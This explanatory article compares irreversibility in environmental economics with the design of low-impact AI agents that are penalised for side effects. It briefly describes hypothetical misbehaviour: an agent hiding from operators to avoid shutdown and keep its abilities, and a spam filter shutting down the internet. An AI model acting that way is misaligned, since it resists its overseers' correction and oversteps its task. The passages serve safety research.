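# When doing nothing is also irreversible: two-sided irreversibility and low-impact agents

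## What does it mean for both acting and waiting to be irreversible?

A choice has two-sided irreversibility when acting and waiting each destroy something that nobody can recover. Suppose a gardener has two old oaks, one of which shows signs of a fungal disease. If she cuts it down now, she loses a tree that may have been healthy, and no replacement will grow as large in her lifetime. If she waits until summer, the leaves will show whether the tree is diseased, but by then the fungus may have spread through the roots and killed the second oak, which would be just as permanent a loss.

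Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly in environmental policy, where the question is whether to pay for a remedy now or find out more first. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have worked on the related problem of building AI agents that do their task without permanently changing the rest of the world. Most of their designs treat doing nothing as safe, or at least neutral, but the gardener has no safe or neutral option.

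### Irreversible damage and sunk costs

Every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates two more useful meanings. In the everyday one, an effect is irreversible when restoring the earlier state is impossible, or extremely difficult on any timescale that matters. Such an effect justifies caution only if it is also large and harmful. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent, but few people would design a policy to prevent it.

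Economists usually use "irreversible" to describe a sunk cost, which is a cost that nobody can recover once it is paid. Money spent on advertising is sunk. Office equipment is a partly sunk cost because it sells second-hand for less than it cost, while money in a bank account is not sunk at all. Damage to nature also varies in how reversible it is. A cleared forest may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much like the old one but has a different ecology.

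A sunk cost affects the timing of a decision only if the decision-maker might learn something by waiting. The option value of waiting is what she gains by keeping the decision open until she knows more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that a government can preserve or convert to farmland. Nobody knows yet whether the forest is worth a lot (it might hold valuable genetic material) or a little. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, preserving it yields 320. If the forest proves nearly worthless, waiting and then preserving it yields 60, while waiting and then farming yields 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a pledge to preserve the forest whatever happens is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out before choosing is worth 230, because the government can switch to farming in the bad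 case. The option value is the difference, 40. Clearing the forest today is therefore justified only if it returns more than 230, rather than the 190 required by a comparison that ignores the option to decide later.

This is the logic behind the irreversibility effect, the classic result in the field. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Because logging cannot be undone, they argued that its expected benefits should be reduced to account for the options it closes. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, set out the conditions under which it is better to hold back, even when delay has a downside: future benefits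 are uncertain, the investment is irreversible, the decision-maker can expect to learn more, and either the choice is all-or-nothing or benefits rise linearly with the amount invested. More generally, they say the effect holds when a decision-maker who expects better information makes a first choice at least as flexible as the one she would make if she expected worse information. The effect does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about average outcomes has a reason to hold off logging.

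In the redwood case, though, leaving the forest alone keeps both possibilities open, because the loggers can always come next year. The result favours doing nothing because it is the reversible option.

In climate policy, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Greenhouse gases accumulate, and some stay in the air for centuries, so a later policy cannot quickly undo the effects of a decade of waiting. Reducing emissions also commits resources that cannot be recovered. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, a paper on pollutants that build up over time, showed how these two facts pull in opposite directions. A society that expects to learn more might emit less today for fear of lasting damage, or might invest less in pollution control for fear of paying for equipment it turns out not to need. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental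 Economics*, treated both kinds of irreversibility in the same way. If a government makes coal-burning utilities install scrubbers, or firms scrap working machines for more efficient ones, that money is gone whatever scientists later discover. Acting now also prevents damage that nobody could repair later, which Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit". Conventional cost-benefit analysis leaves out both. Omitting the sunk cost biases it toward adopting the policy at once, and omitting the sunk benefit biases it toward waiting, so whether society should act or wait depends on the size of each.

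Sunstein makes the same point when he writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He adds that a remedy can do permanent damage of its own, beyond the money spent on it. A country that replaces some of its coal power with nuclear power, for example, swaps one lasting environmental risk for another. The gardener faces the same problem, because her remedy means losing a tree.

### Agents that should change as little as possible

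The idea of a low-impact agent comes from a worry that some goals are harmless only when a weak system pursues them. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give the example of an AI system told to filter spam from an email account. A very powerful system could satisfy that instruction by shutting down the internet. A list of prohibited side effects would have to grow with the system's power, so Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising the system for changing the world in any important way. It would then filter a few more messages and otherwise leave things alone. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this work, describes the aim as the "do nothing else" part of a task.

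Later researchers mostly put the idea into the language of reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a program, the agent, moves an environment from state to state by choosing actions and collects a numerical reward along the way. In the version by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each time step $t$

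$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action in that state, and $r$ is the task reward. The action leads to the state $s_{t+1}$, which the designers compare with a baseline state, $s'_{t+1}$. The function $d$ measures how far $s_{t+1}$ deviates from the baseline. The impact penalty is $\lambda d$, where the weight $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much the deviation counts against the task reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the same general form and find that it covers most proposals in the literature.

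Penalizing irreversible acts, rather than banning them, lets an agent still do useful tasks that require them. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that could save a few seconds by walking through a vase with a robot that has to make an omelette. Both would break something permanently, so a ban would stop the omelette as well as the accident. With a penalty, the designers can choose $\lambda$ so that the penalty is larger than the small reward for the shortcut but smaller than the large reward for the omelette. If the penalty for each breakage is 0.5, the reward for the shortcut is 0.1 and the reward for the omelette is 5, the robot walks around the vase and cracks the eggs.

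The baseline needs a precise definition of "doing nothing". The usual choice is the noop, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. In simple test worlds, the agent can choose the noop instead of moving up, down, left or right. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a more drastic baseline, the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To give that world a tiny but real probability, they suggested sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that could, on rare occasions, interrupt it.

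Three baselines recur in the literature. As an illustration, a household robot starts work at nine in a room with a lit candle and moves a chair at ten. By eleven, the candle has burnt out.

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, with the candle burning and the chair in its old place.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start, with the candle burnt out and the chair in its old place.
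- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action, with the candle burnt out and the chair already moved.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli observe in *Conservative Agency* (2019) that each choice of baseline assumes something about how people have arranged their surroundings. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that it suits people's purposes. One who uses the inaction baseline assumes that people have set suitable processes going, such as a burning candle, and one who uses the stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to whatever the agent does.

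The stepwise comparison alone can miss delayed effects. If an agent sets a vase on a moving conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, when the comparison is made, and breaks only afterward. Designers therefore add an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on. They run one from the actual state and one from the baseline, and compare the two futures.

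### Measuring the deviation

That leaves $d$. Krakovna and colleagues build it from reachability, which expresses how easily an agent can get from one state to another:

$$R(x; y) := \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the agent's current state and $y$ is a state it might want to reach. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 shrink the result with every step. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and $\max_\pi$ selects the policy with the highest average. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state that the agent can reach with certainty in three steps has reachability $0.9^3$, about 0.73. Reachability is 0 for a state the agent can never reach and 1 for the state it already occupies.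 If $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter, and $R$ is the highest probability of ever reaching $y$ under any policy.

One could define the deviation as $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject this measure because it hits its ceiling too soon. Once an agent has broken one vase it cannot return to the baseline, the deviation is 1, and breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. Their alternative is relative reachability, the average loss in the ability to reach states, compared with the baseline:

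$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s} \ell(s), \qquad \ell(s) = \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\big)$$

Here the loss $\ell(s)$ is the reachability of state $s$ from the baseline $s'_t$ minus its reachability from the actual state $s_t$. Taking the maximum with 0 discards gains in reachability. The sum is over all possible states, and dividing by their number, $n$, gives the average.

Suppose a house has two rooms and two vases. The agent can be in either room and each vase can be whole or broken, so there are eight states. In the baseline both vases are whole, and the agent can reach all eight states. With $\gamma_r = 1$, walking into the other room gives a deviation of 0, because the agent can walk back. Breaking one vase makes four of the eight states permanently unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking both makes six unreachable, so the deviation is 0.75. The rejected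 measure would give 1 whether the agent broke one vase or both.

Attainable utility, a similar measure introduced by Turner and colleagues, compares how well the agent could achieve various goals. The designers pick a set of goals, each with its own reward function, and estimate how much reward the agent could still collect if it pursued each one from now on. They make the same estimates for the baseline, then add up or average the differences. The goals need not resemble anything people want. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly drawn goals were enough to produce an agent that avoided side effects. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are linked. A factory robot that wrecks an expensive machine becomes less able to achieve almost any goal that involves making things, including whichever goal its designers should have given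 it.

The two measures also treat gains differently. Relative reachability, as defined above, uses a truncated difference, which penalizes the agent when it can reach less than it could from the baseline but not when it can reach more. Attainable utility uses an absolute difference, which penalizes a change in either direction. Krakovna and colleagues note that a designer can combine either rule with either measure. Turner and colleagues give a reason to penalize an agent for becoming more able. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. By hiding in the factory, it would keep abilities that it loses in the baseline, and a rule that penalizes only losses would not discourage this.

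*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as a common baseline in work on side effects. It distinguishes a baseline for measuring impact from a standard for judging how well an agent has performed. The distinction matters because a deviation of zero means only that the agent has made no difference, and the outcome may still be bad.

Suppose a low-impact robot is in charge of the two oaks. If it fells the first tree, it can no longer reach any state in which that tree stands, so it is penalized. If it waits and the fungus kills the second tree, it gets no penalty under either inaction baseline, because the robot does nothing in the baseline too, and the tree dies there as well. Turner and colleagues list the lack of a penalty for not acting among the merits of the stepwise baseline. The starting-state baseline would register the dead oak, but it would also register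 every other permanent change in the garden, whoever or whatever caused it. Not penalizing inaction would have done little harm with the redwoods, since leaving them alone kept every choice open. But the gardener can lose a tree by waiting, and neither inaction baseline counts that loss.

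## How do economists compare the sunk cost of acting with the sunk cost of waiting?

Economists express both sunk costs in money and subtract one from the other. Pindyck does this in a two-period model of pollution policy, in which a government can act now or wait ten years to decide, when it will know how harmful the pollution is. In a related model, the government can act at any time, and in his main example it should wait until the benefits of acting are about twice the cost.

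### Acting now or deciding in ten years

Suppose an industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. The pollutant builds up, as carbon dioxide does in the air, and a fixed share of it disappears naturally each year:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = E - \delta M$$

Here $M$ is the stock of pollutant in the environment, $E$ is yearly emissions, and $\delta$ is the decay rate, which is 2% a year in Pindyck's base case. The lower $\delta$ is, the longer the pollution lasts. Pindyck also multiplies $E$ by an absorption factor, the share of emissions that reaches the environment. He sets it to 1, and *When Can Environmental Profile and Emissions Reductions Be Optimized Independently* (Framstad, 2013) drops it as redundant.

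Each ton in the stock does $\theta$ dollars of damage a year. Today $\theta$ is \$20, and in ten years it will change permanently to \$10 or \$30 with equal probability. For example, new farming methods might make the pollution less harmful, or population changes might make it more harmful. The government can end all emissions permanently by paying $K$ = \$2 billion, none of which it can recover.

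Pindyck discounts future costs at a rate $r$ of 4% a year. A ton emitted today does less damage each year, because part of it has decayed, and later damage also counts for less. Over all time, the damage adds up to $\theta/(r+\delta)$, or \$333 when $\theta$ is \$20. If the industry goes on emitting forever, the present value of the damage from all its future emissions is

$$V(\theta) = \frac{E\,\theta}{r(r+\delta)}$$

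At $\theta$ = \$20, $V$ is \$2.5 billion. Under a conventional cost-benefit analysis, acting now would be worthwhile because $V$ exceeds the \$2 billion cost by \$0.5 billion.

That calculation compares acting now with never acting. The government could also wait ten years and pay only if the pollution turns out to be harmful enough. The break-even value of $\theta$ is \$16, where $V$ equals $K$. If $\theta$ rises to \$30, stopping emissions is worth \$3.75 billion and the government should pay. If $\theta$ falls to \$10, stopping them is worth \$1.25 billion and the government should not pay.

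To compare acting now with waiting, Pindyck calculates two amounts. The opportunity cost of acting now, $F_C$, is the expected saving that the government gives up by not waiting. If it acts now, it pays $K$ for certain. If it waits, there is only a one-in-two chance that it ever pays, and the payment comes $T$ = 10 years later, when discounting makes a dollar worth $e^{-rT}$, or 67 cents. Therefore

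$$F_C = K\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-rT}\right) = \$1.330 \text{ billion}$$

The opportunity benefit of acting now, $F_B$, is the expected damage that the government avoids by not waiting. It has two parts:

$$F_B = V(\theta_0)\left(1 - e^{-rT}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,V(\theta_L)\,e^{-rT} = \$0.824 \text{ billion} + \$0.419 \text{ billion} = \$1.243 \text{ billion}$$

The first part is the damage from the next ten years of emissions, which are certain to happen if the government waits. Much of that damage comes after year ten, when $\theta$ will have changed to \$10 or \$30, but the average of the two is still \$20, so using $\theta_0$ = \$20 gives the right expected value. The second part is the damage from emissions after year ten if $\theta$ falls to its low value, $\theta_L$ = \$10. In that case a government that waited would never stop the emissions, which would keep doing modest harm.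 If $\theta$ rises to \$30 instead, the government stops the emissions in year ten, so there are no later emissions to count.

$F_C$ is larger than $F_B$ by \$0.087 billion, so the government should wait, even though the policy's expected benefits exceed its cost by 25%. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, when Pindyck changes his assumptions.

| Change to the base case | $F_C$ | $F_B$ | Better choice, and by how much |
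|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Pollution decays more slowly ($\delta$ = 0.01) | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act, by 0.162 |
| Future damage is more uncertain ($\theta$ becomes \$0 or \$40) | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |
| Both of these changes | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait, by 0.341 |
| The government can recover 90% of $K$ | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act, by 0.098 |

Pindyck reads the second row as an effect of irreversibility. When pollution lasts longer, acting now has a larger sunk benefit, which here is large enough to make acting the better choice. But slower decay also increases the total damage each ton does, so even by the conventional calculation the policy's net gain doubles from \$0.5 billion to \$1 billion. The decay rate affects $F_B$ only through $V$. If the yearly damage per ton were a sixth lower in every case, $V(\theta_0)$ would be \$2.5 billion again, $F_B$ would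 return to \$1.243 billion, and waiting would again be better by \$0.087 billion. In this model, then, the best decision is the same for long-lasting pollution and short-lived pollution that does the same total damage.

### Why only good news affects the value of waiting

The third row is more surprising because the case for waiting becomes almost six times as strong even though Pindyck makes the bad outcome worse, raising it from \$30 to \$40. He also lowers the good outcome from \$10 to \$0, so the average stays at \$20. If the pollution is harmless, the government now loses nothing by letting later emissions continue, so the second part of $F_B$ disappears. $F_C$ stays the same because there is still an even chance that the government would regret having paid.

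Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". It is a version of Ben Bernanke's "bad news principle", which applies to companies considering investments they cannot undo. Bernanke's rule, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), is to invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. The project's possible gains in good times don't affect the value of waiting, because a company that waited would invest in those cases anyway. A pollution policy is also an investment, but it is worthwhile when pollution is harmful. Learning that pollution is harmless is therefore good news for the public, even though it means that \$2 billion just spent on stopping it was a mistake.

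Pindyck's two amounts can be rearranged to match Bernanke's rule:

$$F_C - F_B = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-rT}\left[K - V(\theta_L)\right] - \left(1 - e^{-rT}\right)\left[V(\theta_0) - K\right]$$

The first term is the expected regret that waiting avoids. If $\theta$ falls to \$10, a government that acted at once will have spent \$2 billion to prevent \$1.25 billion of damage, a net loss of \$0.75 billion. Weighted by its one-in-two chance and discounted over ten years, that loss is about \$0.25 billion. The second term is the cost of delay, the net gain of about \$0.16 billion that the government misses by starting ten years late. If $\theta$ falls to \$0 in the good outcome instead, the loss is the full \$2 billion, so the expected regret rises to \$0.67 billion while the cost of delay stays the same.

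The formula also shows how much the choice between acting and waiting depends on the speed of learning. Pindyck chose the ten-year delay arbitrarily. With his other numbers unchanged, waiting is better only if the news arrives within about 14 years. If it took 20 years, acting now would be better by \$0.107 billion. And if the government already knew that $\theta$ would stay at \$20, acting could not be a mistake, and waiting would only postpone the gain.

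The good news principle holds only under certain conditions, so a government cannot always ignore the worst case when deciding whether to wait. One condition is that the average outcome stays the same. Suppose scientists discover that the bad outcome is \$50 rather than \$30, while the good outcome is still \$10, and that today's damage is \$30, the new average. $F_B$ then rises to \$1.655 billion, and acting now is worth \$0.326 billion more than waiting. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, draws the same distinction for catastrophes. The possibility of a catastrophe usually raises the expected benefit of cutting pollution, which is a reason to cut more. The good news principle concerns only the effect of a wider spread of outcomes around the same average.

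Another condition is that damage is linear, meaning that it rises in proportion to the uncertain quantity. In the two-period model, doubling $\theta$ doubles the damage, so the average value of $\theta$ is enough to calculate the expected damage from ten more years of emissions. Pindyck also describes a case where this condition fails, in which the concentration of a long-lived pollutant is uncertain and the harm to health rises faster than the concentration. The government can relax its limits if the concentration turns out to be low, but if it turns out to be high, even very strict limits will take years to bring it down. A high concentration is therefore the outcome that leads to regret, and greater uncertainty is a reason for stricter limits now.

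The remedy must also still work later, at the same price. In the two-period model, a government that gets bad news in year ten can pay \$2 billion and stop all further emissions, so its mistake is limited to ten years of pollution. But if the gardener waits until summer, cutting down the first oak may no longer save the second. If the government's remedy stopped working within ten years, waiting would be the same as never acting, and acting now would be better by \$0.5 billion, as in the conventional calculation.

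### When the government can recover some of the cost

Pindyck next drops the assumption that acting is completely irreversible and supposes that the government can cancel the policy in year ten and recover a fraction $\varphi$ of $K$. This could happen if part of the cost is a series of payments that the government can stop. If companies and consumers know that the government might cancel the policy, they will probably put off some of their investments until year ten, which leaves more of the cost to recover.

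The government would cancel only if the refund were larger than the damage from letting emissions resume. If $\theta$ falls to \$10, that damage is \$1.25 billion, so $\varphi$ must be above 0.625. Below that level, the right to cancel is worthless and waiting wins by \$0.087 billion as before. Above it, the two amounts become

$$F_C = K\left[1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\varphi)e^{-rT}\right], \qquad F_B = V(\theta_0)\left(1 - e^{-rT}\right)$$

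$F_C$ and $F_B$ are both smaller than before. $F_C$ falls because a government that acts too soon loses \$0.2 billion instead of \$0.75 billion. $F_B$ falls because, if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless, the government will let emissions resume whether or not it acted at first. With $\varphi$ = 0.9, $F_C$ falls by \$0.60 billion and $F_B$ by only \$0.42 billion, so acting now becomes the better choice by \$0.098 billion.

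The break-even value of $\varphi$ is 0.754, so the government should act at once only if it can recover at least about three quarters of its money. If $\varphi$ is between 0.625 and 0.754, it would cancel the policy after good news, but it still does better by waiting. Pindyck finds the break-even point with possible outcomes of \$0 and \$40, but it is the same for \$10 and \$30 because $\theta_L$ no longer appears in either formula. The value of $\theta_L$ still determines whether cancelling is worthwhile. If the pollution might prove completely harmless, the government would cancel for any refund, but a small refund does little to make acting now attractive. With $\varphi$ = 0.1, waiting is worth \$0.438 billion more than acting now.

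Pindyck doubts that governments can often recover so much. He cites the money spent on equipment and also the political costs, because major policies are hard to adopt and to change afterward.

A government might also limit its risk by acting on a smaller scale. Pindyck considers a case in which each additional ton costs more to eliminate than the last, so it may be best to cut only some of the emissions. A government that acts now would spend \$0.668 billion to cut about 108,000 of the 300,000 tons. One that waits would cut 212,500 tons after bad news and only about 4,000 after good news. Waiting is still better, by \$0.068 billion. If the first ton costs \$1,000 to eliminate instead of \$4,000, larger cuts are worthwhile whatever the news, and acting now is better by \$0.076 billion. These figures assume that the government can make only one cut, so they leave out the option of starting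 small and cutting more later, which might be better than either choice.

### When the government can act at any time

In the two-period model, the government can act on only two dates, and all new information arrives on the second. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, removes both restrictions. The yearly damage per ton, $\theta$, changes continuously and at random. It has no trend in the base case, and its changes have a standard deviation of 20% a year. The government knows the current value of $\theta$ but not its future values. It must choose a threshold, $\theta^*$, at which it will pay $K$ and end emissions permanently.

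A conventional analysis would again set the threshold at \$16, where $V$ equals $K$. Pindyck shows that the government should multiply this figure by a factor that depends on the uncertainty:

$$\theta^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma - 1}\cdot\frac{r(r+\delta)K}{E}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the yearly standard deviation, and the formula for $\gamma$ applies when $\theta$ has no trend. With $r$ = 0.04 and $\sigma$ = 0.2, $\gamma$ and the factor are both 2. The threshold is therefore \$32, at which point stopping emissions costs \$2 billion and prevents \$4 billion of damage.

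The benefits have to be so large because acting uses up a valuable option. At today's \$20, acting would bring a net gain of \$0.5 billion, but the option to act later, at a time the government chooses, is worth \$0.78 billion. As $\theta$ rises, the gain from acting grows faster than the value of the option. At \$32 both equal \$2 billion, and the government no longer has any reason to wait.

The factor of two depends on the inputs. If $\sigma$ is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold rises to almost \$60, nearly four times the conventional figure, and if $\sigma$ is 0.8 it is about \$158. Lowering the discount rate to 2% a year reduces the threshold to \$13.96, so at today's \$20 the government should act at once. The factor rises to about 2.6, but the conventional threshold falls to \$5.33 because future damage counts for more. Pindyck argues that uncertainty deserves more attention than it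 gets in policy debates, which often focus on the discount rate. He says plausible discount rates for climate policy range only from about 2% to 5%, while plausible values of $\sigma$ vary much more.

The decay rate affects the conventional threshold but not the factor. Even if the pollution never decayed, the conventional threshold would be \$10.67, the factor would still be 2, and a government facing damage of \$20 per ton should wait until the damage reached \$21.33. However permanent the pollution is, the factor can't fall below 1, so greater uncertainty always means a longer delay in this model. Pindyck explains that acting commits the government to a large sunk cost and changes emissions forever, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. The same factor applies if the government can reduce emissions gradually, because each small cut is also permanent.

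His explanation assumes that the harm from waiting builds up gradually. But some losses, such as the death of an oak or the extinction of a species, happen all at once, so a short delay can do as much permanent damage as a long one. The formula leaves out such losses.

Later work confirmed the formula for linear damage but not some of Pindyck's other solutions. Framstad (2011), in *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, gave a complete proof of the linear case and showed that Pindyck's solution was wrong when damage rises with the square of the stock. Pindyck accepted the correction. Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, found a subtle error in the derivation and solved the problems numerically instead. The correction also applies to the continuous-time part of the 2001 paper that contains the two-period model. In that part, Pindyck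 had found that benefits must be more than twice the cost when both the damage per ton and the stock are uncertain.

Whether past pollution matters also depends on whether damage is linear or squared. With linear damage, the threshold is the same whether the air is clean or already heavily polluted because, as Framstad explains, existing pollution will do the same damage whatever the government decides. With squared damage, each new ton does more harm when the stock is already large, so the government should act at a lower value of $\theta$.

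Greater uncertainty can favour acting earlier or later, depending on the kind of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023), the government does not know whether the cost of pollution is rising or falling on average. It revises its estimate as it observes the cost, and it should act once it is confident enough that the trend is upward. The confidence it needs rises over time. Larger random fluctuations lead it to act later on average, as in Pindyck's model. But if the possible trends are steeper in both directions, it acts earlier on average, even though it is more uncertain about the future.

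Uncertainty about the stock of pollution can also favour acting sooner. Pindyck let the stock fluctuate at random and assumed that damage rises with the square of the stock. He found that larger fluctuations raised the stock at which the government should act, to 25.75 million tons in the most uncertain case. Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that Pindyck's equations allowed the stock to fall below zero, which is impossible. Ruling this out lowered the threshold to 18.5 million tons. Saphores then considered fluctuations that grow with the stock, as they might if higher concentrations of greenhouse gases made the weather more variable. Cutting emissions then also reduces future fluctuations, and if the uncertainty is large enough, the government should cut emissions immediately.

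## Which irreversibility wins in the economic models?

Neither irreversibility wins in every economic model. Accounting for both leads to deeper emissions cuts today in some models and smaller cuts in others. Much of this difference arises because an irreversible choice affects today's decision only if, in some possible future, the government would want to undo more of it than it can.

### When a government would want to undo its choice

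Kolstad was the first to analyse both irreversibilities together, according to Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*. In Kolstad's model, a government chooses its emissions and its investment in pollution-control equipment in each of two periods, and between the periods it learns more about the damage from emissions. Two limits make its choices irreversible. Emissions cannot be negative, so after bad news the government can stop emitting but cannot take gas out of the air. The equipment is long-lasting, so after good news the government can stop buying more but has to wait for the old equipment to wear out.

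Imagine first that the government could undo anything, and let $M$ be the stock of gas and $A$ the amount of equipment that it would then choose for the first period. Before the second period, a share $\delta$ of the gas decays and a share $w$ of the equipment wears out. After bad news the government would want a stock of $M_{\text{bad}}$, and after good news it would want equipment of $A_{\text{good}}$. The limits matter only if at least one of these inequalities holds:

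$$(1-\delta)M > M_{\text{bad}}, \qquad (1-w)A > A_{\text{good}}$$

Suppose the stock is 100 units, 10% of it decays, and the government would want only 80 units after bad news. Even if it emits nothing more, 90 units remain, which is 10 too many. A government that foresees this will emit less today. But if it would want 95 units after bad news, it can emit 5 more, so the fact that emissions can't go below zero doesn't affect today's choice.

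Equipment works the same way. If the government buys \$10 billion worth and 40% of it wears out, \$6 billion worth is left. If the government would want only \$4 billion worth after good news, it is stuck with \$2 billion worth that it does not need, which is a reason to buy less today. If it would want \$7 billion worth even after good news, it has nothing to regret.

These inequalities fit Kolstad's findings, as Fisher reports them. Either irreversibility, or both, can change today's emissions. Which is stronger depends on how fast the pollutant decays compared with how fast the equipment wears out, and on how much damage people expect.

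In a second paper from 1996, Kolstad added both limits to a simulation based on DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and the climate. Sunk equipment had a significant effect on today's investment, but irreversible emissions had none. Fisher explains that a society in this simulation can make up for investing too little at first by investing a bit more later. It never reaches a point where it would want negative emissions, so the limit on emissions never binds.

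Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, left out equipment and studied the limit on emissions alone. They asked whether a government that expects to learn more should emit less today. Larry Epstein's general test for such questions, published in 1980, uses the amount that a slightly larger first choice would add to later welfare, as a function of the probabilities the decision-maker assigns to each outcome after the news. If this function is concave, better information never calls for a larger first choice, and if it is convex, better information never calls for a smaller one. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither condition. An irreversibility effect is still possible, because Epstein's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, a point Narain and colleagues stress about later tests of this kind.

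Ulph and Ulph then found their own sufficient condition for the prospect of learning to justify lower emissions in the first period. It applies when a government that expects to learn nothing, and so plans for average damage, would emit nothing in the second period and would go below zero if it could. Bad news would not change second-period emissions, since they are already at zero. After good news, the government might start emitting again, adding to the gas left from the first period. If damage rises faster than the stock, each unit of leftover gas would then do more harm than under the original plan, so it is better to leave less of it.

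This condition is hard to meet, because the government must want to stop emitting completely even if damage turns out to be average. Narain and Fisher (1998) report in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* that the condition no longer held when Ulph and Ulph simulated a model with many periods. In that model, the prospect of learning led to higher emissions today, because a government that can respond to bad news later has less reason to guard against it now.

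Dangl and Wirl (2007) showed that the irreversibility of emissions changes the best policy only if the future impact of today's emissions is uncertain. A government that knew the impact in advance would have no reason to emit gas that it would later want to remove.

### Why Narain and Fisher reached opposite results

In Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher's 1998 paper, lasting pollution had a stronger effect than sunk capital. In their 2002 paper, *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, they found that sunk capital had a much stronger effect.

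In both models, a person who stands for the whole society receives a fixed income each period and either consumes it or invests it in equipment that reduces emissions. Consumption causes emissions, and a climate catastrophe may happen. This capital is sunk if the person cannot turn it back into consumption. The stock of greenhouse gas is irreversible if it decays very slowly or not at all. The table compares the simulations in which the probability of a catastrophe rises with the stock of gas.

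| | Narain and Fisher, 1998 | Fisher and Narain, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the model | No final period | Two periods of ten years |
| Capital compared | Fully convertible and half convertible | Every level from fully convertible to fully sunk |
| Effect of making capital harder to convert | None | First-period investment falls from about \$30 billion to zero |
| Decay rates compared | 50% and 30% per period | Every rate from 100% to zero |
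| Effect of slower decay | Consumption falls by 10% to 35%, and investment rises | First-period investment rises, by at most \$1.4 billion |

The model's time horizon explains much of the difference. In a model with no final period, equipment keeps wearing out, so a person who wants to keep a steady amount has to go on buying it. She never wants to convert any back into consumption, so it doesn't matter whether she could. *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher, 2000) illustrates this with two simulations. When the person starts with little equipment, consumption is the same throughout whether capital is convertible or sunk. When she starts with too much, she can consume the excess at once if capital is convertible, but has to wait for it to wear out if capital is sunk.

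The two-period model ends after the second period. If the climate has not warmed by the second period, the equipment has no further use, and its owner would like to consume all of it. Convertible capital is therefore cheap insurance, because she gets most of her money back if there is no warming, whereas with sunk capital she loses all of it. The limit on converting capital is certain to bind if there is no warming, so it strongly affects what she buys today.

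A short horizon has the opposite effect on the gas. In a model with no final period, slower decay adds to the harm in every later period. Fisher and Narain explain that in the two-period model, even very different decay rates barely change the concentration within ten years, so second-period damage barely changes.

The simulations also define irreversible capital differently. The 1998 paper lists convertibility values of 1 and 0.5, so its "irreversible" capital is still half convertible, while the later paper goes to zero. Neither decay rate in the 1998 simulation is close to zero, although Narain and Fisher cite an estimate that 13% to 18% of emitted carbon dioxide will stay in the air for several thousand years. The 1998 simulation's convertibility values and decay rates probably make the measured effects smaller than they would be with fully irreversible capital or gas.

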